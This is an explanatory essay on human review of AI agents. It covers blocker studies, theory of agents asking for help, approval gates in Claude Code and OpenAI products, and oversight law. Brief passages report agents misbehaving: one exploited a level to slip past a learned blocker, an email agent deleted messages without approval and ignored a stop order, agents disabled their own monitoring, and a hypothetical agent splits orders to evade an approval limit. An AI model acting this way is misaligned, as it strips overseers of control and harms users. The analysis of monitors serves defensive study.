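| Road Runner | The agent's character dies on the first level | 0.0001 deaths per frame, against 0.005 with no oversight |

For the first 4.5 hours, a researcher watched every frame of a slowed-down game. Whenever the agent chose a catastrophic action, the researcher substituted a safe one, and the agent received a penalty. The team then trained a second program, the *Blocker*, to imitate the researcher's decisions and set it to block in doubtful cases. The Blocker replaced the researcher for 12 to 24 hours of play at normal speed. Agents that learned without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

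The Blocker could replace the person, but the agent never became safe enough to run without it. In a comparison, agents that received large penalties for catastrophes but were never blocked kept causing them at a low rate. Even after one agent had mastered Pong, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and 30%. As it continued to learn, it forgot what it had learned about dangers it no longer met.

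An early Blocker for Road Runner kept deaths rare until about 16 million frames into training. Then the agent learned to score more points by dying in a corner of the screen and replaying part of the first level, and the Blocker didn't recognise that position as dangerous. Deaths rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight because the agent's behaviour had changed while the Blocker stayed the same. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the Blocker's 20,000 training frames and retrained it, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

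Saunders and colleagues also estimated how much human time such a scheme needs:

time = seconds to judge one frame × frames per catastrophic frame × catastrophic examples needed

For Pong this was 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or a little over four hours. The time was short only because the untrained agent attempted catastrophes often. Once the agent had learned to avoid them, it attempted about one in 100,000 frames, and collecting 120 examples would have taken 110 days. A company that waits for a good model before training an automated reviewer on its mistakes could have the same difficulty. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms to explore, the researchers estimated at least a year of watching.

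The method also needs an environment slow enough for a person to step in, and in these games a last-moment correction was always enough to avert the catastrophe. Robotics researchers have since automated more of the reviewer's job. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a learned program decides when to interrupt a robot that is still learning, what correction to make and when to hand control back. A person can still take over as a last resort.

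### When an agent can afford to ask less

The agent could instead decide for itself when to ask a person for help. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) worked out when this can be safe even though some mistakes are permanent.

Without help, no method can guarantee safety. Suppose an agent has two buttons it has never pressed. One leads to lasting success and the other to lasting ruin. If pressing them is the only way to learn which is which, the agent can only guess. The model therefore includes a *mentor*. In each round, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks, and if it asks, it learns what the mentor would do there.

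Let μ be the chance of getting through one round without a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The chance of getting through all T rounds is the product of the T values of μ. The agent's shortfall, which the researchers call *regret*, is the mentor's product minus the agent's:

R = (μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T for the mentor) − (μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T for the agent)

An agent that is 99.9% safe in each round has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe for 1,000 rounds. If its mentor never causes a catastrophe, the agent falls short of the mentor by 63 percentage points. The researchers want this shortfall to approach zero as the number of rounds, T, grows. They also want the number of questions to grow more slowly than T, so that the agent asks in a shrinking share of rounds.

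The agent can skip a question only if earlier answers carry over to new situations. Plaut and colleagues call this assumption *local generalization* and write it as

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖

Here x is the current situation, x′ is an earlier one, π(x) is what the mentor would do in x, and ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two situations. Reusing the mentor's answer from x′ can change the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L times that distance. If refund requests differ only in their amount and L is 0.001 per dollar, reusing the answer to a request that differs by $5 lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most half a percentage point.

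A simplified refund desk shows how an agent's questions to its mentor can become rare. Suppose the mentor approves every refund up to $50 and refuses anything larger. The agent knows there is a single cut-off but not what it is. Once the mentor has approved $40 and refused $60, the agent can approve anything below $40, refuse anything above $60 and ask only about amounts in between. Each answer narrows that range. If amounts are spread evenly between $0 and $100, the agent asks about 14 questions on average in the first 1,000 requests and about 27 in the first million, and it never makes a mistake.

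The example depends mostly on the agent knowing what kind of rule the mentor follows, and on nobody choosing requests to make its job hard. A customer who always requested an amount inside the gap could keep the agent asking the mentor for as long as it refused to guess.

The general results depend on similar conditions. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the mentor's rule can be anything, an agent that asks in a shrinking share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even with local generalization and a mentor who never errs. Their positive result requires the rule to come from a known family that is simple enough to learn. Either an opponent can force only a limited number of mistakes on the best learner (a finite *Littlestone dimension*), or the family can sort only a limited number of situations in every possible way (a finite *VC dimension*) and the situations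 do not cluster too tightly. Rules with a single cut-off have a finite VC dimension but not a finite Littlestone dimension, so the guarantee for refunds requires that the amounts not cluster too tightly.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extended the result from avoiding catastrophe to doing a job well in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. The agent's actions now affect which situations come next, and nobody resets it after a mistake. The researchers compare its total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. Under some looser measures, an agent that does irreversible damage in the first round can still score well by doing the best it can afterward. Their algorithm follows an ordinary learning method in familiar situations and asks for help in unfamiliar ones. Its shortfall relative to the mentor and its number of questions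 both grow more slowly than time. Earlier guarantees of this kind covered only a finite number of situations, so the agent could eventually ask about every one.

Even if the total shortfall grows more slowly than time, the average shortfall per step can take very long to shrink. The guaranteed limit on the total grows roughly as T to the power (2n + 1) ÷ (2n + 2), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of measurements that describe a situation. Ignoring constants, after a million steps the average shortfall could be about 3% of the maximum reward with one measurement and 53% with ten. Getting it down to 1% would take 100 million steps with one measurement and 10⁴⁴ with ten, and describing an office worker's inbox takes far more than ten. These are worst-case limits, and a real agent might do much better. The theorem proves that an agent can become self-sufficient safely, but it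 doesn't give a company a usable estimate of how long that would take.

Local generalization is also hard to achieve for an agent that works with language. "Delete the old draft of the contract" and "delete the old contract" are nearly the same sentence, and an agent that treated them as similar could destroy the only signed copy. The theory requires only that some distance measure places such cases far apart, but developers have to find one.

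The shortfall is also relative to the mentor's performance, so the agent inherits the mentor's weaknesses. An agent that matched mentors as careless as Anthropic's testers could still do a great deal of damage. The mentor must answer before the agent acts, so the design can't be used to drive a moving car. The agent must also follow the rule about when to ask, and a model with aims of its own might not. The theorem therefore assumes part of the alignment that review is supposed to make less necessary.

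### Three labels in Magentic-UI

Developers of current agents mostly decide in advance which actions need a person. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, describe a research prototype from Microsoft that browses the web, runs code and edits files. Its developers give each type of action one of three labels:

| Label | Example | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Always irreversible | Uploading a file | A person must approve it |
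| Maybe irreversible | Clicking a button | A language model judges whether a person must approve it |
| Never irreversible | Scrolling a page | It goes ahead |

The middle label exists because a click can open a menu or place an order. The judge only determines whether an action needs approval, so a person still decides whether to allow any action it flags. Magentic-UI also uses its own browser, so it doesn't start out logged in to the user's accounts. Users can restrict it to a list of websites and must then approve any visit outside the list.

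Mozannar and colleagues tested how much occasional help improves the agent's work. They gave it 162 question-answering tasks that require searching the web, doing calculations and reading files, and used a second language model to simulate the user. Working alone, the agent completed 30.3% of the tasks. When the simulated user had extra information about each task, the agent completed 51.9% and asked for help in only 10%. When the simulated user ran on a stronger model but had no extra information, the agent completed 42.6% and asked for help in 4.3%.

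The first gain is large for so few questions, but much of it may have come from the informed user also supplying the final answer in 18% of tasks, when the agent had produced none. The experiment measured completed tasks, not prevented harm, so it doesn't show how often the judge fails to flag a dangerous click.

Twelve people then tried the system on tasks such as ordering a pizza. They wanted to approve payments, emails and subscriptions, but half saw no need to approve adding an item to a shopping cart. Four wanted a third choice, besides yes and no, that would let them change the plan. One participant noticed that the agent was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial website and decided to trust it anyway.

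### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode goes further, because its automated reviewer makes most decisions without asking anyone. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the route that a proposed action takes:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead. So do actions that the user has allowed with a narrow rule.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder go ahead, because the user can inspect and reverse them later.
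3. Everything else, including commands, web requests and changes outside the project, goes to the reviewer. A quick first check answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking.
4. If the first check flags the action, the reviewer considers it again and reasons at length before deciding.
5. If it blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way.
6. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and a person has to decide. If it is running where no one can answer, the session ends.

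The reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, which Anthropic removed so that the agent couldn't argue the reviewer into a bad decision. This partly addresses the worry about Karnofsky's tool, which is that whoever proposes an action also describes it to the person judging it. The reviewer also doesn't see the results of earlier actions, since a web page or file might contain instructions planted by an attacker. A separate program scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious text.

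The reviewer must decide whether the user authorised this particular action. In one of Anthropic's internal incidents, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server as well. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. The reviewer should block the server deletion, because the request was vague and the deletion would be irreversible.

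Anthropic measured errors on three sets of actions:

| Error | First check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions wrongly blocked (10,000 from Anthropic's staff) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions beyond what the user wanted, but allowed (52) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Invented attempts to leak data, but allowed (1,000) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second check cuts false alarms from about 850 to 40 in 10,000, but lets through more than twice as many dangerous actions. The 17% miss rate is the most relevant figure for everyday mistakes but also the least certain. It represents about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. Anthropic considers auto mode a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise skip permission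 requests, but arguably worse for anyone who reads every request carefully.

An independent test gave much worse results. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026) introduced AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests for server maintenance and similar work. Each request leaves unclear what is permitted or how much risk is acceptable. Auto mode allowed 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. It lets some types of action through without a check, so more than a third of all actions in the test never reached the reviewer. Of the actions it did check, the reviewer allowed about 70% of the unauthorised ones and blocked about 32% of the legitimate ones.

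These figures are compatible with Anthropic's 17%, and with the 89% of clearly dangerous commands that a later version caught in August. AmPermBench's requests are ambiguous by design, and Anthropic found its reviewer weakest when consent was ambiguous. But the figures mean that an automated reviewer has no single catch rate. A company whose staff give precise instructions could reasonably expect results close to Anthropic's, while one whose staff write "tidy this up" should expect worse.

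The fallback to a person also offers less protection than it seems to. An agent that takes one unauthorised action and meets no objection never triggers it. When the agent does stop, the person must make the kind of decision that Yan's participants often got wrong.

OpenAI's Codex has a similar arrangement called Auto-review. Codex works inside a *sandbox*, a closed-off part of the computer, and has to ask before it acts outside it. A separate agent judges the request by the user's intent, the security policy and the likely impact. OpenAI separates the two roles because an agent trained to finish tasks is under pressure to treat an approval requirement as an obstacle.

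### Approval rules for OpenAI's dots

OpenAI brought staged autonomy to a much wider public when it launched its personal agents, called *dots*, on September 29, 2026. According to OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of the announcement, a dot runs on the GPT-6 Astra model, has its own cloud computer, can connect to more than 4,000 apps and can work around the clock. Dots can schedule meetings, arrange travel and debug software, among other jobs (CBS News, *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*). On December 2, OpenAI extended dots to subscribers of its cheaper Plus plan worldwide.

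The user decides how quickly to reduce review. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* tells users that they choose what the dot may do on its own, can review its work and can pause it at any time. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that a television the user bought recently now costs $300 less. It checks the shop's price-match policy by itself but requests the refund only after the user approves. Approval is again required only for the step that affects the world outside the workspace. A user who has approved ten refund requests may well let the dot send the eleventh alone, but ten good requests would be weak evidence because, by the rule of three, they are compatible with a failure rate of more than one in four.

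Purchases require stricter approval. In November OpenAI began introducing ChatGPT Wallet, a payment feature, for some American subscribers. According to OpenAI's release notes, *Примітки до релізу* (2026), the user sees the merchant, the items, the total and the chosen card before a dot pays, then authorises the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan. The dot never receives the real card number. A dot that wrongly decided it already had permission therefore couldn't complete the payment, because it can't provide the scan. The display of the merchant and amount is also similar to the plain-language requests in Yan's experiment.

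ChatGPT agent, an earlier OpenAI product from 2025, used different defaults for different actions. It asked for confirmation before sending an email and had a "Watch Mode" that paused when the user became inactive (VentureBeat's *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT agent that gives ChatGPT its own computer*). But when it asked for the user's opinion and got no reply, it sometimes went ahead without one (the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*). A user who had seen it wait before sending an email could easily have assumed it always waited.

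### Why "ask me first" is not a gate

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, gave an agent access to her email. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs on the user's own computer. Yue told it to suggest which messages to archive or delete but to do nothing until she approved. It started deleting messages anyway. Yue wrote on X that she told it from her phone to stop, but it carried on, and she had to run to the computer to shut it down.

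Yue had tried the same arrangement for weeks on a small test inbox, where it worked well. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and her real inbox, unlike the test one, was large enough to exceed that limit. The software therefore condensed the earlier part of the session into a summary, and by Yue's account the instruction to wait was lost.

An instruction to ask first is part of the text the model reads, so it works only if the model retains it, interprets it correctly and follows it every time. If a model sorting 10,000 messages does this 99.9% of the time, it will delete about ten without asking. In October 2026, OpenAI described agents that had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

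An *enforced gate* sits in the software that carries out the model's requests. The model can request a deletion, but the mail program does nothing until it receives approval through a channel the model can't use. The gate works even if the model has forgotten the rule, misread it or decided that it doesn't apply. If Yue had given the agent an account that could read and label messages but not delete them, the worst result would have been several hundred wrong labels.

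A gate works only if it covers every route to the same effect. If an agent must ask before using the "delete" button but also holds the password to the mail server, it can delete mail without asking, so the gate is in practice only an instruction. A message telling the agent to stop is also only an instruction, because the model has to read and obey it. Switching off the agent's access to the mailbox works whether or not the model obeys. An enforced gate guarantees only that someone gets the question, and that person may still answer carelessly. Compared with an instruction, which relies entirely on the model's alignment, a gate shifts some of the burden to the reviewer.

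### A promotion rule for an email agent

None of these designs specifies how much evidence should justify each reduction in review. The following rule is a worked example built from the harm formula, not a published standard. Suppose an office sends 200 emails a day to customers it already knows. A harmful email, such as one with a wrong price, costs $500 on average, and nobody can take it back. The office accepts an expected loss of $50 a day. It plans three stages:

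- **Drafts only.** The agent's account has no permission to send, and a clerk reads and sends every email.
- **Delayed sending.** The mail server holds each email for 30 minutes and then sends it unless the clerk stops it. When no clerk is on duty, the emails wait.
- **Unreviewed sending to known contacts.** Emails go out at once if the office has written to that address before and the message has no attachment. All other emails stay at an earlier stage.

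Suppose the clerk catches 80% of harmful drafts but only 50% during the delay, when it's easier to let an email go. The formula then gives the highest harmful share the office can accept, and the rule of three gives the number of clean emails it needs to see first:

| Stage | Catch rate | Highest harmful share | Clean emails needed before it starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts only | 80% | 0.0025 | 1,200 |
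| Delayed sending | 50% | 0.001 | 3,000 |
| Unreviewed sending | 0% | 0.0005 | 6,000 |

The first 1,200 emails can be unsent replies to old messages. The next 3,000 come from the drafts stage, which takes 15 working days. If the agent doesn't change, those 3,000 also count towards the 6,000, so the delayed-sending stage takes another 15 days. One harmful email among the 6,000 would raise the final requirement to about 9,500.

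"Clean" has to describe the email as the agent wrote it, before the clerk's corrections. The clerk's approval isn't enough, because a missed error would count as a success, so someone else has to compare each email with the order records. At two minutes per email, checking 6,000 takes 200 hours and costs $6,000 at $30 an hour. If the clerk spends a minute on each email, ending review saves at most $100 a day, so the checking takes at least 60 working days to pay for itself. An office that switches to a new model every two months would never recover the cost. It might sensibly keep delayed sending, or exempt from review only a narrow class of emails, such as those about delivery dates, where mistakes do little harm.

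The office also has to measure the clerk's catch rate. It can plant 50 wrong emails among the real ones, with the mail server set to discard them if the clerk lets them through. If the clerk stops 25, the true rate could be as low as about 36%, and a cautious office would require 3,840 clean drafts instead of 3,000. The clerk may behave differently during the delay than when reading drafts, so the office should start the second stage with a small part of its mail and repeat the measurement there.

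The rule needs conditions for stepping back as well:

- Three harmful emails come to light within ten working days. The agent returns to delayed sending.
- An email discloses one customer's information to another. The agent loses permission to send anything until someone has found the cause.
- The office changes the model, its instructions or its tools. The agent returns to drafts and the count starts again.
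- A message is unlike those in the record, for example a legal threat from a regular customer. That reply alone goes to the clerk as a draft.

If every harmful email is discovered, an agent at exactly the permitted rate would meet the first condition by chance in about 8% of ten-day periods, and an agent at a quarter of that rate in about 0.2%. An agent that became ten times worse than permitted would send about one harmful email a day and return to review within about three days. But some errors stay hidden, since few customers complain about a price that is too low. The office should therefore keep checking a random 20 sent emails a day. This check would be slow to reveal a problem, because even an agent ten times worse than permitted would produce a harmful email in that sample only about once every ten days.

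All these numbers come from periods of review, and a model that has learned to satisfy a reviewer may behave differently once review stops. But the record can mislead even if the model's behaviour stays the same, because review changes the situations the model meets. When a clerk corrects an agent's wrong delivery date, the customer replies to the right one. Without the clerk, the customer replies to the mistake, and the agent has to continue a conversation distorted by its own error, a situation its record doesn't cover. Robotics researchers have long dealt with a version of this problem. *UniIntervene++* cites DAgger, a method in which an expert says what to do in situations the learner's own actions have led to, as well as those the expert would have reached.

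Customers may also behave differently once they discover that nobody reviews the agent's replies before they are sent. A few may start asking for discounts they wouldn't have requested from a clerk.

The office can test for some of this before committing. During delayed sending, the mail server could pick a random 10% of emails after the agent has written them and send them without showing them to the clerk. The agent can't adjust its work to a choice that hasn't been made yet, and some conversations will now contain its uncorrected mistakes. If the harmful share among later emails in those conversations is much higher than in the record under review, that record was too favourable. At 20 emails a day, collecting 6,000 would take 300 working days, so the test can reveal a large change in a few weeks but can't confirm the final target in that time. The office could also keep a small random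 share under review permanently, so that the agent could never be sure an email would go unreviewed.

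## Laws and standards that rely on prior human review

The office in the last example could stop reviewing its agent's emails whenever its own figures allowed. If the agent had been refusing loans or identifying people from camera footage, the law might have required a person to stay involved. The main rules differ in what has to happen before an output takes effect and what can wait until afterwards:

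| Rule | Before the output takes effect | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most high-risk systems | Nobody has to approve each output | Someone must be able to reverse it or stop the system |
| EU AI Act, some biometric identification | Two people must confirm the match | The same powers apply |
| EU data protection law, serious decisions about a person | A person must take a real part in the decision, unless an exception applies | Under most exceptions, a person must look at the decision again if asked |
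| US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act | The customer should get a chance to correct an order | Without that chance, the customer can cancel an order made by mistake |
| Singapore's framework for AI agents (voluntary) | A person should approve high-stakes and irreversible actions | The company should audit how well people review |

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, puts heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current rules on human oversight. Developers must design these systems so that the people assigned to oversee them can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

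- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse an output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system in a way that leaves it in a safe state.

Only some of these powers can be used before an output takes effect. A recruiter who disregards a recommended rejection keeps it from reaching the applicant, but one who reverses a rejection acts after the applicant has received it. Article 14 sets no minimum time for review and no minimum share of outputs that must be reviewed. But it requires oversight to match the system's risks and autonomy, so a regulator could demand prior review where correcting an output later would do little good.

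The article requires approval before action in only one case, when a system identifies people at a distance, for example by comparing a face on camera with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Recital 73 of the act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains that a wrong match can have serious consequences. It allows the two people to work for the same organisation, and one of them may be the system's operator.

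The word "separately" matters because a second person who sees the first one's approval and goes along with it adds almost no protection. EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person check for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, even though a false match in police work can lead to an arrest.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for systems in the listed areas, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives a start date of 2 August 2028. According to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*, the amendment also stops the act from applying directly to machinery and lets the Commission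 add AI requirements under the separate machinery law, so the robot arm beside the glass vials would probably fall under that law instead.

### Decisions made solely by machine

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an older EU law that has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention.

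Under guidelines that European data protection authorities finalized in 2018, a company can't avoid the rule by having a clerk click "confirm" on every refusal. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and their involvement must be more than a token gesture. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It ruled that the agency's automated calculation of a score can itself count as the decision if a lender "draws strongly" on that score, even though the lender formally makes the decision.

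Article 22 has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. That replaces prior review with later correction, which can come too late. For example, a family that gets a mortgage refusal overturned after a month may already have lost the house to another buyer.

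In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR so that a company could automate a decision necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

### A chance to correct an order

American contract law addresses a smaller problem, customers who type the wrong number. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted, defines an *electronic agent* as a program that acts "without review or action by an individual". This definition covers both ordinary online checkouts and AI agents.

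Suppose a customer wants 10 lamps and types 100. Under section 10, the customer can cancel the order if the shop's program gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. Arizona Legislature's *44-7010. Effect of change or error* is one state's version of the rule. To cancel, the customer must tell the shop promptly, follow its reasonable instructions for returning the lamps, and not have used or benefited from them. The shop's terms and conditions can't remove this right.

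The drafters' comments suggest that shops can easily avoid such cancellations by adding a confirmation screen that repeats the order before it goes through. If the customer overlooks the extra zero there too, section 10 no longer allows them to cancel, and only the general law on mistakes might help. Shops don't have to offer this chance to review, but those that don't must bear the cost of some errors. The comments also recognise that some benefits can't be returned. A customer who buys access to information by mistake can send back the file but still knows what was in it.

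The protection covers only the individual's own errors. If a customer's AI assistant misreads "10 lamps" and orders 100, section 10 gives the customer no right to cancel. The comments attribute an order to the person whose program placed it, and another section allows two programs to form a contract even if no individual reviewed the terms. A customer who lets an assistant place orders without reviewing them therefore takes on a risk that the law removes from someone who types the order. This makes an approval step, such as the fingerprint or face scan in OpenAI's wallet, more important.

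### Singapore's approval checkpoints

Rules written for AI agents deal with reversibility more directly. Singapore launched its framework for AI agents on 22 January 2026, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore introduces new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. The country's technology regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), revised it in May. Companies choose whether to follow it.

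IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) treats reversibility as one of the factors that determine how much harm an agent could do. An agent that schedules a meeting on the wrong day can move it, whereas one that emails outsiders can't take the message back. IMDA recommends human approval at four kinds of checkpoint:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final medical or legal decision
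- irreversible actions, such as deleting data permanently, sending messages or making payments
- unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median
- anything the user wants to approve, such as purchases above a certain amount.

If nobody can be reached, or the agent tries something that no approval policy covers, the action should not go ahead. IMDA also prefers controls in the surrounding software to instructions in the agent's prompt, which the agent may "forget", as Yue's agent did.

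One company's use of these ideas shows how hard it is to judge reversibility. Dayos, which automates office systems, scored its own IT requests by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% fell into the lowest tier, which the agent and the requesting employee settle without an engineer. Another 30% need an engineer's approval. The agent doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes and new software releases.

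The lowest tier includes access requests, which Dayos counts as fully reversible. The company can withdraw access, but an employee who wrongly receives it may already have read everyone's salaries. A reviewer audits a sample of these decisions every two weeks, so the employee could read the salaries well before an audit.

IMDA gives unusually specific advice on checking the reviewers. It recommends tracking how often they reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. A low rejection rate may mean that the reviewers approve everything or that the agent performs well. To tell which, a company would need to plant errors or run a second, more careful check.

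Another voluntary scheme, the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026), scores agents from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, with separate scores for autonomy and reversibility. A single 3 puts an agent in the highest risk tier, so good review can't make up for irreversibility. An email agent would be in that tier even if a clerk approved every message, because nobody can recall a message once it is sent. An advantage of this rule is that the tier doesn't depend on how many errors the clerk catches. But the tier also wouldn't change if the office stopped reviewing messages, although the expected harm could rise several times over.

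The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities by more than 100 contributors, includes a companion report on agents, which finds that approval of each action is "already showing strain". Perplexity and Anthropic warned of approval fatigue in a US government consultation, and Microsoft argued for sending reviewers only high-impact or uncertain actions. The companion report also cites Google DeepMind research that expects attackers to exploit approval fatigue, for example by deliberately wearing reviewers out. It recommends relaxing approval as an agent demonstrates reliability, but acknowledges that regulation does not yet account for granting autonomy this way.

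### Failing a task instead of avoiding a rule

An approval requirement is of little use if the agent finds a way around it. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports that the 37-page draft is meant to guide the development of models in 2027 and beyond. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above finishing a task. Models must accept being shut down, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules to finish it.

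Suppose a purchasing agent needs a manager's approval for any order over $5,000, and a discount on a $9,000 order ends at 5 pm while the manager is on a plane. An agent that follows the code lets the discount lapse, but one that aims only to finish the task might place two orders for $4,500, neither of which needs approval.

The code describes how Microsoft wants its models to behave, so by itself it gives no more assurance than any other instruction. The Singapore Consensus calls for a firmer safeguard from developers, shutdown controls that sit outside the agent's reasoning and that the agent can't tamper with. The code and these controls work well together, because an agent that doesn't look for ways around a control is less likely to find a gap its designers missed.

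### Weapons

The AI Act doesn't cover military systems, and no treaty deals specifically with weapons that choose their own targets. On November 21, 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for these weapons. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to draft a text. The governments didn't decide whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

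The experts will also have to settle what a person must review. A draft under discussion in 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which could mean approving each target or only approving limits in advance, such as allowing a weapon to attack only armoured vehicles in one valley for two hours. If approving limits is enough, nobody would necessarily see a target before the weapon fired. Approving each target offers more protection in principle, but the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado did approve the target, with only the system's wrong classification to go on.

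### The argument for requiring review

These rules differ in detail, but the case for requiring a person to review outputs rests on five premises. None of the texts sets them out in this form.

1. A person is present before the output takes effect.
2. That person has time to consider it.
3. They understand it well enough to recognise a harmful one.
4. They have the authority to refuse it.
5. They are answerable for the result, so they have a reason to take care.

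If all five are true, the person should stop most harmful outputs.

An inspector can check the first premise fairly easily by looking for an approval step in the software. The second is harder to check, and none of the rules described here sets a minimum time for review. A reviewer with 500 requests in an eight-hour day has just under a minute for each. If the company adds agents and the requests grow to 5,000, the reviewer has less than six seconds for each, although the approval step looks the same. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists this problem among the dangers of many agents working together, because oversight can become saturated faster than people can intervene.

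How well a reviewer understands an output depends on the reviewer as well as the output. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* reports that governance specialists don't think oversight can catch every problem, because it requires someone with enough training to know when a result looks wrong. X0PA, a recruitment software company in IMDA's framework, teaches recruiters where its agents tend to fail, for example by misreading unusual career paths. A recruiter who knows this can look more closely at a rejected applicant who spent five years at sea. Tencent's coding agent explains complicated commands in plain language before asking for approval, which should help if the explanation is accurate and mentions the important side effects.

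Reviewers with the authority to overrule software may not use it if approving takes less effort. If recruiters have to write a paragraph to overrule the software's ranking but can accept it with one click, most will accept it. IMDA suggests requiring a written reason for high-risk actions whether the reviewer approves or rejects them, which removes that bias. When agents from two companies deal with each other, a reviewer may also have no authority over the other company's agent. For example, a hotel that stops its own agent from confirming a booking can't stop the traveller's agent from cancelling the flight.

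The fifth premise gives the reviewer a motive, but fear can't supply the understanding or authority that the other premises require, or the time if the reviewer has only six seconds.

### False reassurance and misplaced blame

Ben Green examined 41 policies that provide for people to oversee algorithms used by governments. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he argues that people mostly can't do what the policies expect and that the policies make flawed systems look acceptable. The first objection fits the low rates at which people catch wrong X-ray suggestions and problems in permission requests.

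Suppose a welfare office wants to buy a program that scores claims for fraud, and critics show that it often wrongly flags people with irregular earnings. The office replies that a caseworker makes every final decision, and the supplier adds that the program only gives advice. In practice the caseworkers follow the score, but nobody has to defend its accuracy. Without the promise of human review, the office might never have been allowed to buy the program. Review can therefore increase harm even when each reviewer catches a few errors, because it lets a bad system into use. In the harm formula, the catch rate c would rise slightly while the number of actions N would go from zero to thousands.

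Green would require an agency first to justify using an algorithm at all, and then to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could review and approve both before the agency adopted the system.

Madeleine Clare Elish's objection concerns the fifth premise. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the operator closest to an automated system can similarly protect the system's reputation by absorbing the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. She cites Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its speed sensors iced over and the autopilot disconnected. Public accounts focused on the pilots' errors, though years of automated flying had given the pilots little practice at handling the aircraft in such conditions.

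The aftermath of the Uber crash in Tempe partly fits this pattern. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging the company. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The operator had been looking at a phone, so the blame had a basis. But Uber had chosen the one-second delay before hard braking and had assigned one person to keep watch through long stretches in which nothing happened. If the law holds the reviewer responsible but doesn't hold the company responsible for the reviewer's workload, the company has little reason to reduce that workload.

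### Testing reviewers and keeping the power to refuse

One reply to Green's first objection is to test human review before anyone relies on it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests for the AI Act, ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on how well oversight works. A checklist can establish that a stop button exists and that staff have attended a course, while an experiment can establish whether staff notice errors.

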